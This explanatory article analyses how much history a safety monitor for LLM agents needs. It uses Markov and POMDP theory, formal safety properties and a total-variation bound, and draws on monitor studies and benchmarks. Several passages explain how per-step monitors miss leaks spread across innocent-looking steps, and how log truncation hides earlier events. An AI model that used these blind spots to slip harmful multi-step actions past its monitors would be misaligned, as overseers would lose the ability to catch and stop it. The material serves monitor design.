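# Per-step safety monitors for LLM agents, the Markov assumption and the cost of keeping history

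## What a monitor sees, and what the Markov property says

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model acts through software tools. It opens files, runs commands, queries databases or sends email until the task is done. A safety monitor is a second program that watches the agent and flags or blocks harmful actions. Its designer must decide how much of the run it looks at. A per-step monitor judges each action from what it receives at that moment and stores nothing. A trajectory-level monitor may also take earlier steps into account, which requires extra processing. Whether a per-step monitor is good enough depends largely on the Markov property, a condition from probability theory that holds when the present situation already contains everything about the past that matters for the future.

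### The agent loop and the monitor's place in it

Most agents run on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming agent. The software assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model reads the prompt and returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs any tool call, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the extended prompt back to the model. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the one before it. The text the model reads at a given moment is its context.

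A step is one action and its result. A run's trajectory is all of its steps in order, its history is the steps recorded so far, and its transcript is that history written out as text.

A monitor can check a tool call before it executes, when a block still prevents the harm, or after the result comes back, when more information is available but the action has already happened. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language that is mostly used for checks before execution. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check and a response. In the paper's example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the agent has to ask the user for confirmation.

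Handwritten rules cannot cover millions of tool calls, so other monitors use a language model as the judge. Anthropic describes a classifier that decides whether each tool call by its coding agent, Claude Code, may run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the tool outputs and the agent's own messages, and a separate probe screens tool results for planted instructions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, which uses this classifier, since August 14, 2026, unless the user had already chosen another default.

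A monitor's observation is what it receives at one step. The designer chooses this observation, so two monitors on the same agent can have very different ones.

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) opens with an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails the summary to someone outside the organisation. Each action is routine office work, and a reviewer who looked at any one of them alone would probably approve it, but together they leak data. The paper uses the term safety drift for a run in which every action looks safe in its immediate context while the run as a whole breaks a safety rule.

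In a second run, the agent reads a published press release, saves its summary under the same file name and emails that file to the same address. If the monitor sees only the email call at the last step, with the attachment's name but not its text, the two calls are identical. A per-step monitor that passes both misses the leak, and one that flags both stops a harmless email. Using a more capable model as the judge does not help, because nothing in its input distinguishes the two runs. Showing it the attachment might help, if the text reveals where it came from. Many rules, including one against sending out confidential material, require memory of earlier steps.

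### The Markov property

A bag holds two red sweets and one green one, and you eat one a day, picking without looking. Today, the second day, you ate a red one. If that is all you know, the chance that tomorrow's is red is one in two. If you also remember that yesterday's was red, the chance is zero, since only the green one is left. Remembering yesterday's colour therefore improves the forecast. But if you know what is still in the bag, yesterday's and today's colours add nothing.

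The formal statement uses the word state for whatever the forecaster, or the monitor, conditions its judgment on:

P(next state | present state, past) = P(next state | present state)

The Markov property means that once you know the present state, the past does not change the probabilities for the next one. The contents of the bag meet this condition but the colour of today's sweet does not, even though both describe the same process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, explains that the property is best viewed as a restriction on the state and not on the process. The state has to include every aspect of the past that makes a difference for the future. So it makes little sense to ask whether an agent "is Markov" without specifying the state.

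The same test works on the leak. Let the state be the monitor's latest observation, plus a marker for whether a leak has already happened. Suppose 100 runs have just saved a file called summary.txt, 10 of them summarised a confidential document, and half of each group then email the file outside. Given only the present state, the chance of a leak at the next step is 5%. It is 50% for the runs that summarised a confidential document and zero for the others. The past changes the forecast, so this state lacks the Markov property. In this toy case, the state gains the property if it also records whether the agent has read a confidential document.

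The Markov assumption treats a chosen state as if it had the Markov property, and monitor designers make it for practical reasons. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that predicts violations by household robots and self-driving cars, and illustrates it with a robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts and counts how often recorded runs moved from one combination to another. From the state where the stove is off and the agent is in the kitchen, 31 of 184 recorded transitions led to the stove being on. The model therefore gives that event a probability of 16.85%, whether the agent has just walked in or has been washing dishes for an hour. That may well be good enough for predicting when the stove will be turned on. For the ten-minute rule, though, the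 state also needs to include how long the agent has been outside, because "stove on, agent out" covers both the first minute and the ninth.

History augmentation gives a process the Markov property by adding past steps to the state until nothing relevant is missing. In the limit, the state is the entire history, and the equation holds trivially because no recorded past remains outside the state. But the state then grows with every step.

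### What stays hidden

The sweets were an easy case because you could, in principle, look into the bag. An office agent's true situation includes the contents of every file and database it can reach, whatever other users are doing to them, and any notes the agent has stored for itself. A monitor sees part of this at best. Even the outcome of an action can be uncertain. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives the example of a command to turn off the lights that works 90% of the time and otherwise leaves them on because of network delay or some error. A monitor that sees the command but not the lights cannot determine whether the lights are off.

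The survey models this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the true situation has the Markov property, but nobody observes it directly. Each action changes the hidden situation with certain probabilities, and the observer gets a signal that depends on the result. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998), in a standard treatment of the subject, start with the naive approach of acting on the most recent observation alone. A robot in a building would then do the same thing in every stretch of hallway that looks the same. They conclude that acting well requires memory of earlier actions and observations, and they propose keeping that memory as a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible hidden situations, given the history.

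The belief state does not require rereading the history each time, since Bayes' rule updates it from the previous one. If b(s) is the old probability of situation s, the agent takes action a, and observation o comes back, then the new probability of situation s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

T is the probability that the action leads from s to s′, and the formula sums over every s where the agent might have been. O is the probability of seeing o in s′. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

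Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example of a corridor of four squares, with the goal in the third and the other three indistinguishable. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. If a wall blocks the move, the agent stays where it is. At first the agent gives each non-goal square a probability of one third. After it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent now has good reason to think it is in square four, at the east end, even though every observation has been the same.

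A monitor could reason about a file in the same way. Suppose it sees the agent open a document but not its contents, and 20% of the documents in that folder are confidential. The agent then calls a redaction tool. If agents do so after reading 60% of confidential documents and 5% of the others, the probability that this one is confidential rises from 20% to 75%. Unlike the corridor agent, which learns nothing from its own choice to go east, the monitor learns from the agent's choice because the agent has read the document and the monitor hasn't.

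Kaelbling and colleagues note that, given a properly computed belief state, further data about past actions or observations would add no information about the current state of the world, so the sequence of belief states is itself Markov. The belief state also stays the same size however long the run gets, provided the list of possible situations is fixed. But computing it requires T and O, which nobody has for a company's file server. *PABU* (2026), which trains agents to keep a short written belief in place of their full history, acknowledges that neither the environment's dynamics nor the ideal way of summarising a history is known in practice. For a monitor, the exact belief state is therefore useful mostly as a standard for comparison.

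Even a perfect belief about the files and databases would leave out the agent. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) starts from the observation that an LLM acting on its history does not in general act on the belief that history implies. Two histories can justify the same belief about the world, but the model may still respond to them differently, for instance because only one contains a stray remark. To predict the agent's next action, a monitor therefore needs information about the agent's context as well as the files and databases.

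### The agent's context and the monitor's log

This is also the main reason an agent is rarely Markov in its last observation. Suppose the latest tool result is "file saved". Whether the agent now sends an email, and to whom, depends on an instruction the user typed forty steps ago, which is still in the context and which the model rereads before choosing. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues state the general case in the formal model of *ProbGuard*, where the agent selects actions by a policy "conditioned on the interaction history".

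Other formal models build in the stronger assumption. In *AgentSpec*, Wang and colleagues derive the agent's state from the current observation alone, and the model picks its next action from that state and the user's instruction. Taken literally, this means an agent at step forty would have no access to most of what it had found out before, which is not how the loop in Codex works. (Their safety check is less restrictive and uses the whole trajectory so far, plus the planned action.) In *RL-STaR*, a theoretical study of how models learn to reason in steps, Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) state that they let the model read only the current step for simplicity, while standard methods include every previous token. In their example, 1+2+3+4 becomes 3+3+4, then 6+4, then 10, and each line contains everything needed for the next. In office work, the record of the current step often leaves out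 something needed later. For example, "Summary saved" is a good record of the second step in the leak, but it omits the one fact that matters.

A monitor that reads only what the agent reads can miss earlier events, because the agent's software may cut or summarise the context. Bolin explains that when a Codex conversation passes a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter list of items, including an encrypted item that carries over the model's understanding of the conversation. A monitor that reads this list afterwards may find no trace of the confidential file, even though an email about it would still be a leak.

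The monitor's log is separate from the context, so the operator can record each step as it happens and keep it even when the context shrinks. The log can also lack information that the context contains. A monitor that never receives tool outputs, like the Claude Code classifier, cannot look them up later unless another component stored them.

### Four kinds of state

A monitor's state can be one of four kinds. The table shows what each would contain when the agent in the running example tries to send its email.

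| State | Contents at the email step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation | The email call | A language-model judge with no memory of prior steps, tested by Dhodapkar and Pishori |
| Window of recent steps | The email call and the few steps before it | The same judge with the three most recent actions in its prompt |
| Compact state | A few stored facts, such as "has read confidential data" | The true-or-false facts in *ProbGuard* |
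| Full history | Every recorded step since the run began | A judge that reads the whole transcript |

Only the first makes a per-step monitor. Dhodapkar and Pishori also classify their three-action judge as per-step, but its verdict can depend on earlier steps, so it is trajectory-level in the sense defined above.

A three-step window is exactly long enough to cover the leak in this example. If the agent spent ten steps formatting the summary before sending it, the window would no longer include the file read. A compact state avoids this problem if its designer chose the right facts to store. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor stores the most sensitive category of data the agent has accessed so far. That entry can only go up, so ten steps of formatting don't change it. If the designer chose the wrong facts, the evidence is permanently lost. The full history doesn't depend on that choice, but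 it includes only what the log recorded.

How much history a monitor uses is separate from when it gives its verdict, though people often confuse the two. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,139 multi-turn agent trajectories, argues that evaluations of single steps miss the way risk accumulates, while evaluations of whole trajectories typically arrive after the run has ended, too late to stop anything. A monitor can, however, read the history at every step. The benchmark marks the turn where the first observable sign of risk appears and the turn where continuing would lead to irreversible harm. In the running example, these would be the turns where the agent reads the file and sends the email, so a useful warning has to come before the email is sent.

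## When the current observation is enough

A per-step monitor's state can be enough for the verdict or enough for prediction, and people often conflate the two when they ask whether an agent is "Markov enough". It is enough for the verdict if it determines whether the run has broken the rule, and enough for prediction if it forecasts future violations as well as the full history would. A state can meet either condition without meeting the other. A monitor that blocks a forbidden call needs only the verdict on that call, while one that warns people ten steps ahead needs the prediction.

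### Verdicts and predictions

Suppose the rule is "never delete the production database". At step 3 the user tells the agent to clear out the production servers once a migration is finished, and at step 40 the agent issues the delete command. A monitor that saw only step 39 would have had no reason to expect a deletion. But a monitor can judge step 40 without the history, because the command names the production database and deleting it breaks the rule whatever came before.

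Now suppose an agent makes a backup at every step, flipping a fair coin to choose between server A and server B, and a rule forbids two backups in a row to the same server. If the latest backup went to A, the next one has a one in two chance of breaking the rule, and knowing the earlier backups wouldn't change that. The latest observation is therefore enough to predict the chance of a violation at the next step, but checking whether the latest backup broke the rule also requires knowing where the previous one went.

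A per-step monitor can be inadequate even when an agent's actions are Markov. Suppose that at each step, regardless of the past, an agent reads a confidential file with probability 10%, emails someone outside with probability 10%, and otherwise makes a harmless edit. A team that tested whether earlier steps help to predict the agent's next action would find that they don't, and might conclude that a per-step monitor is good enough. But under the rule "no external email after reading a confidential file", the next step is a violation with probability 10% if the agent has already read such a file, and with probability zero if it hasn't. If the latest action was an edit, the monitor can't distinguish these cases from that action alone, so it needs a record of whether the agent has read a confidential file.

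Even the database rule is simple only if the observation shows what the action does. Schneider (2000) warns in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a paper on what monitors can enforce, that a rule against sending messages works only if its designer has identified every way of sending one. The same applies to deleting a database. If the agent writes the delete command into a script at step 10 and runs the script at step 40, the call at step 40 may show only the script's name. The monitor then has to open the script or remember what the agent put in it.

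### An exact test for the verdict

For a large class of rules, we can work out exactly what a monitor must remember. Computer scientists call these rules safety properties, using "safety" in a narrower sense than AI safety does. Informally, a safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, define it more precisely as a rule that, if broken, is broken after a finite number of steps, in a way that no continuation can repair. A rule against leaks is a safety property because nothing the agent does later will unsend the email. "Delete the temporary copy within ten steps" is also one, since a missed deadline can't be undone. "Delete the temporary copy eventually" is not, because the agent could always still do it later.

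Roşu (2012), in *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring*, proves that safety properties are exactly the rules that a monitor with infinitely many states and unlimited computing power can check. But a monitor cannot always prevent the violations it can detect. Schneider gives the example of a deadline. The monitor can enforce a deadline set in steps by halting the agent in time, but it cannot enforce one set in seconds this way, because the clock keeps running after the agent stops.

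Now take two histories, u and v. A monitor may treat them as the same state only if every continuation w breaks the rule after both or after neither:

u ~ v if and only if, for every w, (uw breaks the rule ⇔ vw breaks the rule)

Here uw means the history u followed by the steps w, and w may be empty. The idea comes from a theorem about formal languages that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957.

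To see why the condition is necessary, suppose a monitor is in the same state after u and v, but some continuation breaks the rule only after u. The monitor processes that continuation from the same state in both cases, so it gives the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them.

The condition is sufficient because a monitor can use one state for each class of equivalent histories. If u and v are equivalent, then ua and va are also equivalent for any next step a, because if w can follow ua, then aw can follow u. The monitor can therefore work out its new state from its old state and the latest step, without rereading the history. The number of classes is therefore the smallest number of states with which a monitor can always be right.

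All histories that have already broken a safety property belong to one class, because no continuation can undo the violation. If the safe histories also form a single class, any step the rule permits after one of them is permitted after all of them, so a per-step monitor can catch each violation as it happens. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) calls monitors with a single state memoryless. If the safe histories form two or more classes, no per-step monitor can be right every time.

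In the running example, the agent has just saved a summary of either a confidential file or a press release. The continuation "email summary.txt outside" breaks the rule only if the file was confidential, so the monitor needs a different state for each case. Schneider represents a very similar rule, no Send after FileRead, as a machine with two states, one for before the program has read a file and one for after.

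The number of classes also depends on what the agent can do. Fong notes that a real environment may produce only some of the conceivable sequences. If the agent has no tool that reaches anyone outside the organisation, no possible continuation separates the two histories, so the monitor doesn't need to store anything about the file.

Whether the current observation is enough also depends on what each step records. In Fong's example, a monitor that stores only an unordered set of past events can enforce many more rules if each event includes its position in the sequence. For an office agent, if the file server labels summary.txt as "derived from a confidential file" and the label appears with the email call, a per-step monitor can enforce the rule without any memory. The file server then keeps track of where the summary came from, so the monitor doesn't have to.

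### How much memory different rules need

The table applies the test to five rules. The last column counts only histories that have not yet broken the rule.

| Memory needed | Example rule | What the monitor stores | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never delete the production database | Nothing | 1 |
| One flag | No external email after reading a confidential file | Whether the agent has read one | 2 |
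| A counter | At most three refunds per conversation | The number of refunds so far | 4 |
| A record of where data came from | Send a file outside only if none of its content came from a confidential source | A mark for each file | Up to 2ⁿ for n files |
| No record of a single run is enough | An answer must not depend on another customer's data | Evidence from other runs | The test doesn't apply |

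Some rules require the monitor to look something up but not to remember earlier steps. For example, an airline's agent must not cancel a flight that has already departed, and the monitor can check this in the current database. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) separate such cases from calls that are wrong only because an earlier event is missing, such as cancelling a booking without first looking it up. They tested their monitor on simulated customer service in retail, air travel and telecoms. Of the 1,702 calls it stopped, 411 had a missing or misplaced earlier event. In most of these cases, the agent had tried to act before verifying the customer's identity or reading the relevant record.

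That is about a quarter of the stopped calls, but the figure is rough. Two of the monitor's rules were stricter than the benchmark's own policy, and 164 of the 411 calls broke only those. The figure also leaves out 338 changes made without the customer's confirmation, which Sankar and colleagues count under authorisation, although a confirmation is also an earlier event. The agents were small models (at most 27 billion parameters) that often retried blocked calls. So the count shows that ordinary customer service has many rules about the past, but not how often a stronger agent would break them.

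Many of these rules need only one flag, and some flags can be switched off again. In one of Roşu's examples, a system accepts commands from a user only if the user has logged in and has not logged out since. Other rules need several flags. Under the Chinese Wall policy, which Fong discusses, a consultant who has seen one company's data may not look at a competitor's. The monitor has to store which companies' data the consultant has seen, but not the order in which the consultant saw it.

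Sometimes the order of past actions matters. Fong constructs a rule that permits four actions only in the order a, b, c, d or b, a, d, c. After the first two actions, the set of past actions is the same in both cases, but the next action must be c in the first case and d in the second. A monitor that stores only the set therefore cannot enforce the rule correctly.

Counters handle limits on numbers or amounts. In an example from Sankar and colleagues, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100. A payment of 70 would exceed the budget and one of 40 would not, so the monitor has to store the running total. Counters need little space because a monitor with N possible states needs only about log₂ N bits to store the current one, or about 20 bits for a million states.

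Some safety properties cannot be checked with any fixed amount of storage. Schneider's example is a variable that must equal the sum of all its earlier values at every step. Checking it requires keeping a total that can grow without limit. He adds that the security rules used in real systems seem to need only modest storage.

A record of where data came from is harder to keep. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the request "refund the person who sent me money last week" in their paper on *Sapien*, a system developed at Google. A list of permitted tools would have to include the one that sends money, and would then let the agent send any amount to anyone. Fixed limits on the recipient and amount don't work either, because nobody knows the right values until the agent has read the transaction history. Their monitor stores what the agent read and permits a payment only if the recipient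 and amount match it.

Tiffany and colleagues calculated how many attacks such policies would rule out if an attacker completely controlled the agent. They found 93–95% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Lists of permitted tools ruled out about half as many attacks on Toolathlon. Memory may not account for the whole difference, since these lists also ignore the arguments of each call.

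The monitor also needs a trustworthy record. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which applies formal rules to recorded attacks from existing benchmarks, concludes that rules about history can't be enforced without reliable information about where data came from. If the log shows that the agent wrote a file but not what it had read beforehand, the monitor can't apply a rule that depends on what the agent read.

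A record of a single run, however complete, isn't enough to check a rule about information flow. Schneider explains that whether information passes from x to y depends partly on the values y would take in other possible executions. Suppose a service tells a customer that her delivery address is 12 Mill Lane. To know whether that answer depended on another customer's data, you would need to know what the service would have said if that data had been different.

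Monitors that claim to prevent information flow therefore enforce a stricter rule instead, as Schneider points out. One example is "No external email after reading a confidential file." A monitor can check this rule from a single run, and an agent that obeys it can't email out what it has read. But the rule also forbids harmless emails, such as sending a supplier the lunch menu after reading a confidential contract.

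### A limit on detection

The test above determines whether a monitor can be right every time. Often an observation gives only a partial clue, such as a suspicious file name. A classical result from statistics sets an upper limit on how well a monitor can perform with such a clue, and *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) applies this result to safety monitors.

Let P₀ be the distribution of the monitor's observations in safe runs, and P₁ their distribution in violating runs. The total-variation distance, TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

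Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of safe runs that the monitor lets through. A monitor that flags everything scores 50%, and so does one that flags nothing or tosses a coin. For every monitor,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁)

The proof takes a few lines. Let A be the set of observations that the monitor lets through. It passes a share P₀(A) of the safe runs and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of the violating ones, so

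balanced accuracy = ½ [P₀(A) + 1 − P₁(A)] = ½ + ½ [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]

By definition, the difference P₀(A) − P₁(A) is at most TV. A monitor reaches this limit if it lets through exactly the observations that are more likely in safe runs than in violating ones. Adding randomness doesn't help, because a random monitor is a mixture of fixed ones and its score is the average of theirs.

The same difference is the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. So if TV is 0.3 and the operator accepts false positives in 1% of safe runs, the monitor can catch at most 31% of violating runs.

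This example is a new application of the bound to the office agent, which does not appear in Xu's paper. A run is safe if the agent emails its summary of the press release, and violating if it emails its summary of the confidential file. A monitor that receives only the email call gets the same input in both cases, so TV is 0 and it cannot score above 50%. If the monitor also stores one flag, "has read a confidential file", the flag is off in every safe run and on in every violating run. TV is then 1, and a monitor that uses the flag scores 100%.

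A flawed flag puts the limit somewhere in between. If the log misses one confidential read in ten, the flag stays off in 10% of violating runs, which lowers TV to 0.9 and the limit to 95%. If the log is perfect but 30% of safe runs also involve reading a confidential file for an unrelated purpose, TV is 0.7 and the limit is 85%, provided the monitor has no other information.

Adding earlier steps to the observation never lowers TV, because a monitor could always ignore them. But it raises TV only if those steps help distinguish safe runs from violating ones.

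### How far language models fall below the limit

Xu also measured how close language models come to the limit. In the test, a service handles several customers at once. The monitor reads a session in which one customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and receives an answer. The session is a violation if the answer came from another customer's data.

For each of 40 such details, Xu made a pool of four equally plausible values, drew two, and tossed a coin to decide which one belonged to the customer. The answer alone then contains no clue, so TV is exactly 0. To add a clue, Xu took some of the leaked values from the wrong kind of field, as in "your delivery address is O+". The share of leaks with this mistake equals TV.

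The coin toss replaced the handwritten values used in an earlier version. Two leading language models had checked that version and found no fault in any of the 40 cases. But a simple statistical test showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a monitor could beat chance without knowing anything about the customer. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. The two models' failure to spot the pattern is also a reason for caution about asking a language model whether an observation is enough.

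Nine models served as monitors, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all far behind the best models of late 2026. At a TV of 0, the monitors scored about 50%, which is the best possible result. At a TV of 1, they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right pool scored 100%.

Xu defines the oversight gap as the distance between a monitor's score and the limit. At a TV of 1, the gap averaged 39 points and ranged from 30 to 49. More capable models did not have clearly smaller gaps, but nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

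Much of the gap closed when Xu told the monitors to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested with and without this instruction, the average at a TV of 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of their gap. Xu does not explain the remaining 16 points. At a TV of 0 the instruction didn't help (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the bound requires.

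Another experiment separated the effect of giving the monitor the missing information from that of telling it how to use that information. The session again contained no clue. In one version, the monitor also saw a second run of the same request with a different customer's data in the system. In another, it received the customer's true value from storage. Xu tried each version with and without an explicit rule to compare the values and block the answer if they differed.

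| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The session alone | 50.5% | 50.4% |
| The session and a second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The session and the stored true value | 68.2% | 100% |

The figures are average balanced accuracy, and those in the last row come from six of the models. Monitors given only the session had to predict the second run before they could apply the rule. The predicted value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, because the models usually repeated the value they had just read.

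The stored true value is the closest equivalent of a compact state, since that single fact decides the case. But the fact was not enough without the rule, and one model that had the fact still scored 49%.

Xu repeated the experiment on sessions produced by a real server software bug that delivered one customer's stored data to another. In the main text, Xu reports 51.0% for the session alone, 63.5% with a second run, and 92.6% with a second run and the rule. In an appendix, Xu reports 50.4%, 61.4% and 91.1%, and describes a slightly different comparison, between the faulty software and the repaired version. Both sets of figures show the same pattern as the earlier experiment.

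The rule was less reliable for sycophancy, where a model changes its verdict on a claim to suit the user's stated opinion. Monitors with a second run and the rule averaged 83.9%, but individual models ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o fell from 99% without the rule to 89% with it. An operator who has validated a monitor on one kind of violation therefore can't assume that it will work on another.

Choosing what to compare is difficult too. In another test, Xu let leaks appear in a detail the assistant mentioned in passing. Monitors that compared only the requested field caught 1.4% of these leaks. Monitors instructed to block on any difference caught 90.4%, but they also flagged 75.7% of clean sessions, because harmless details can vary from one run to the next.

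### Longer records without the missing fact

To test whether more history alone helps the monitor, Xu built longer sessions from tool calls and their results, with the customer's detail appearing halfway through. Monitors that saw only the session scored between 49.6% and 50.3% on sessions of 2 to 64 turns. The extra turns made no difference because Xu had generated them independently of whether a leak occurred, so TV stayed at 0.

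For monitors given a second run and the rule, the effect of session length depended on the model. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two of the seven models, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen 2.5 72B, lost up to 39 points. The other five stayed about the same or gained up to 9 points. Scores on short sessions didn't predict which models would fail on long ones.

These sessions were synthetic, and their extra turns were filler by design. In real runs, earlier steps often contain the fact the monitor is missing, as the file read does in the leak. So the sweep is evidence that more history helps only if it contains the missing fact and the monitor can identify what to check, not evidence against using history.

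Xu expresses this by splitting a monitor's shortfall from a perfect score into three parts:

1 − balanced accuracy = (½ − ½ TV) + ½ (TV − TVₖ) + (½ + ½ TVₖ − balanced accuracy)

TVₖ is the part of TV that a monitor with given background knowledge could use. The first term is the error that no monitor can avoid with this record. The second is the error from lacking the knowledge to interpret the record, and the third is the error from having that knowledge but not using it.

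Suppose the history shows that the office agent opened document 4471, which is confidential, but the monitor has no list of confidential documents. If safe runs never involve a confidential document, the full history has a TV of 1, yet the monitor can't tell that document 4471 is confidential. Since more history won't help, the monitor needs the list and an instruction to check every document the agent has opened against it before the agent sends an email.

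## What keeping the full history costs

When a single observation isn't enough, the monitor can read the full history instead. The full history always has the Markov property, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts to store, but this property guarantees less than it seems to. Over a 200-step run, a monitor that rereads the whole transcript at every step also reads about 100 times as much text as one that reads each step once.

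### Why the full history is always Markov

Let xₜ be step t, and let Hₜ be the history up to that point, so that Hₜ = (x₁, …, xₜ). The next history is the present one plus one step:

Hₜ₊₁ = (Hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

For the Markov property to hold, the earlier states H₁ to Hₜ₋₁ must not improve the forecast of Hₜ₊₁ once the forecaster knows Hₜ. They can't, because each of them is the beginning of Hₜ and contains nothing that Hₜ lacks:

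P(Hₜ₊₁ | Hₜ, Hₜ₋₁, …, H₁) = P(Hₜ₊₁ | Hₜ)

This proof assumes nothing about the agent, its tools or the quality of the log. It would hold even for a log of only the length of each tool call. If the log contains "summary saved" but not which document the agent summarised, the history is still Markov, but a monitor reading it can't distinguish the leak from the harmless email.

A Markov state is mainly useful because it recurs. *ProbGuard* could estimate how often the stove comes on because its recorded runs kept returning to the same state. A full history grows with every step, so it never occurs twice in a run. A forecaster could only combine data from runs that had matched exactly since the first step.

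### How many histories there are

If an agent's steps come in ten kinds, such as "read a file" and "send an email", there are 10²⁰ possible histories of 20 steps. If they were all equally likely, the chance of finding a new run's history in an archive of a million runs would be at most one in 100 trillion.

Real agents are much more predictable than that. But even with only two plausible next steps at each point, there would be about a million possible histories after 20 steps and about 10⁶⁰ after 200. These figures count only kinds of step, and a real transcript also contains file names, amounts and times, which make an exact match even rarer.

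A designer might compromise by having the monitor keep only the last few steps. Suppose a model assigns each moment of a run to one of 60 states and predicts the next state from the last k. For each of the 60ᵏ possible sequences of k states, it needs 60 probabilities. These add up to one, so only 59 of them have to be estimated from data, which gives the model 60ᵏ × 59 free parameters.

| Steps remembered (k) | Free parameters | Data from 100 runs of 200 steps |
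|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,540 | 5.6 transitions per parameter |
| 2 | 212,400 | One transition per 11 parameters |
| 3 | 12,744,000 | One transition per 650 parameters |

The designer would need about 360,000 runs instead of 100 to get as much data per parameter at k = 3 as at k = 1. The real requirement is lower because many of the sequences never occur, and it also depends on how precise the estimates have to be. But a safety monitor is meant to catch rare sequences, which have the least data.

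A language model doesn't need the table because it can generalise. It can judge a new 200-step transcript because it has learned from other text what confidential files and outgoing emails are. But the operator pays for every token the model reads, and has to test the model to find out how often its verdicts are wrong.

Generalising from histories can also be harder than generalising from a compact state. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, illustrate this with a combination lock that has ten positions in a row and two possible actions. The right action moves the agent forward one position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. They trained two small neural networks by the same method. The network that received the current position learned the combination within 30,000 training steps. The one that received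 the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000, even though that list determines the position. The lock has only ten positions, but there are 1,024 possible lists of ten actions.

Yuan and Xie then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on three kinds of puzzle. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, the model solved 2.5% of puzzles when it worked from its own past moves and 76.1% when it worked from the current state. In Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the figures were 0.2% and 75.0%. In Sudoku they were much closer, 92.3% and 97.1%.

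These experiments trained agents, not monitors, on puzzles whose exact state the researchers knew. A monitor's designer rarely knows the exact state, and a large language model doesn't have to learn office work from scratch, so the gap for monitors could be much smaller. Still, a history can contain all the necessary information in a form that is very hard for a model to use.

### When old steps stop mattering

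The counts above rest on the assumption that every old step could matter. Theorists have studied when this assumption holds, mostly for planning, the problem of choosing actions that lead to the best expected result.

If the planner sees the true situation at every step, standard methods find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time method for it exists.

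Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) explain in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that the best action may depend on the entire history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, so even writing the plan down can be a problem. A plan that uses only the latest observation is short, but it can be arbitrarily worse than the best plan, and finding the best such plan is still NP-hard.

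The problem is easier for a monitor that only gives verdicts. If the probabilities of each transition and observation are known, it can update its belief with a single formula. But a monitor that has to choose between blocking an action, asking a person and waiting for more evidence must solve a planning problem of its own. The hardness results also describe the worst case. Golowich and colleagues point out that in one of the standard hard examples, the planner receives no information about the hidden situation.

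They therefore ask what happens if every observation is at least somewhat informative. Let b and b′ be two beliefs about the hidden situation, and let Oᵀb and Oᵀb′ be the forecasts of the next observation that follow from them. A problem is γ-observable if, for every such pair,

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. So if two beliefs differ, the forecasts must differ by at least γ times as much. A sensor that reports the true situation half the time and a random situation otherwise has γ = ½.

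Under this condition, earlier beliefs matter less over time. Suppose one observer has followed the run from the start and another joins partway through knowing nothing, and both see the same actions and observations from then on. Golowich and colleagues prove that after t further steps, the expected distance between their beliefs is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ × S, where S is the number of possible situations. A planner can therefore do nearly as well with a window of recent steps as with the full history. With 60 situations and the half-reliable sensor, the upper bound on the expected distance is below 0.1 after 100 steps, though the beliefs may converge much sooner.

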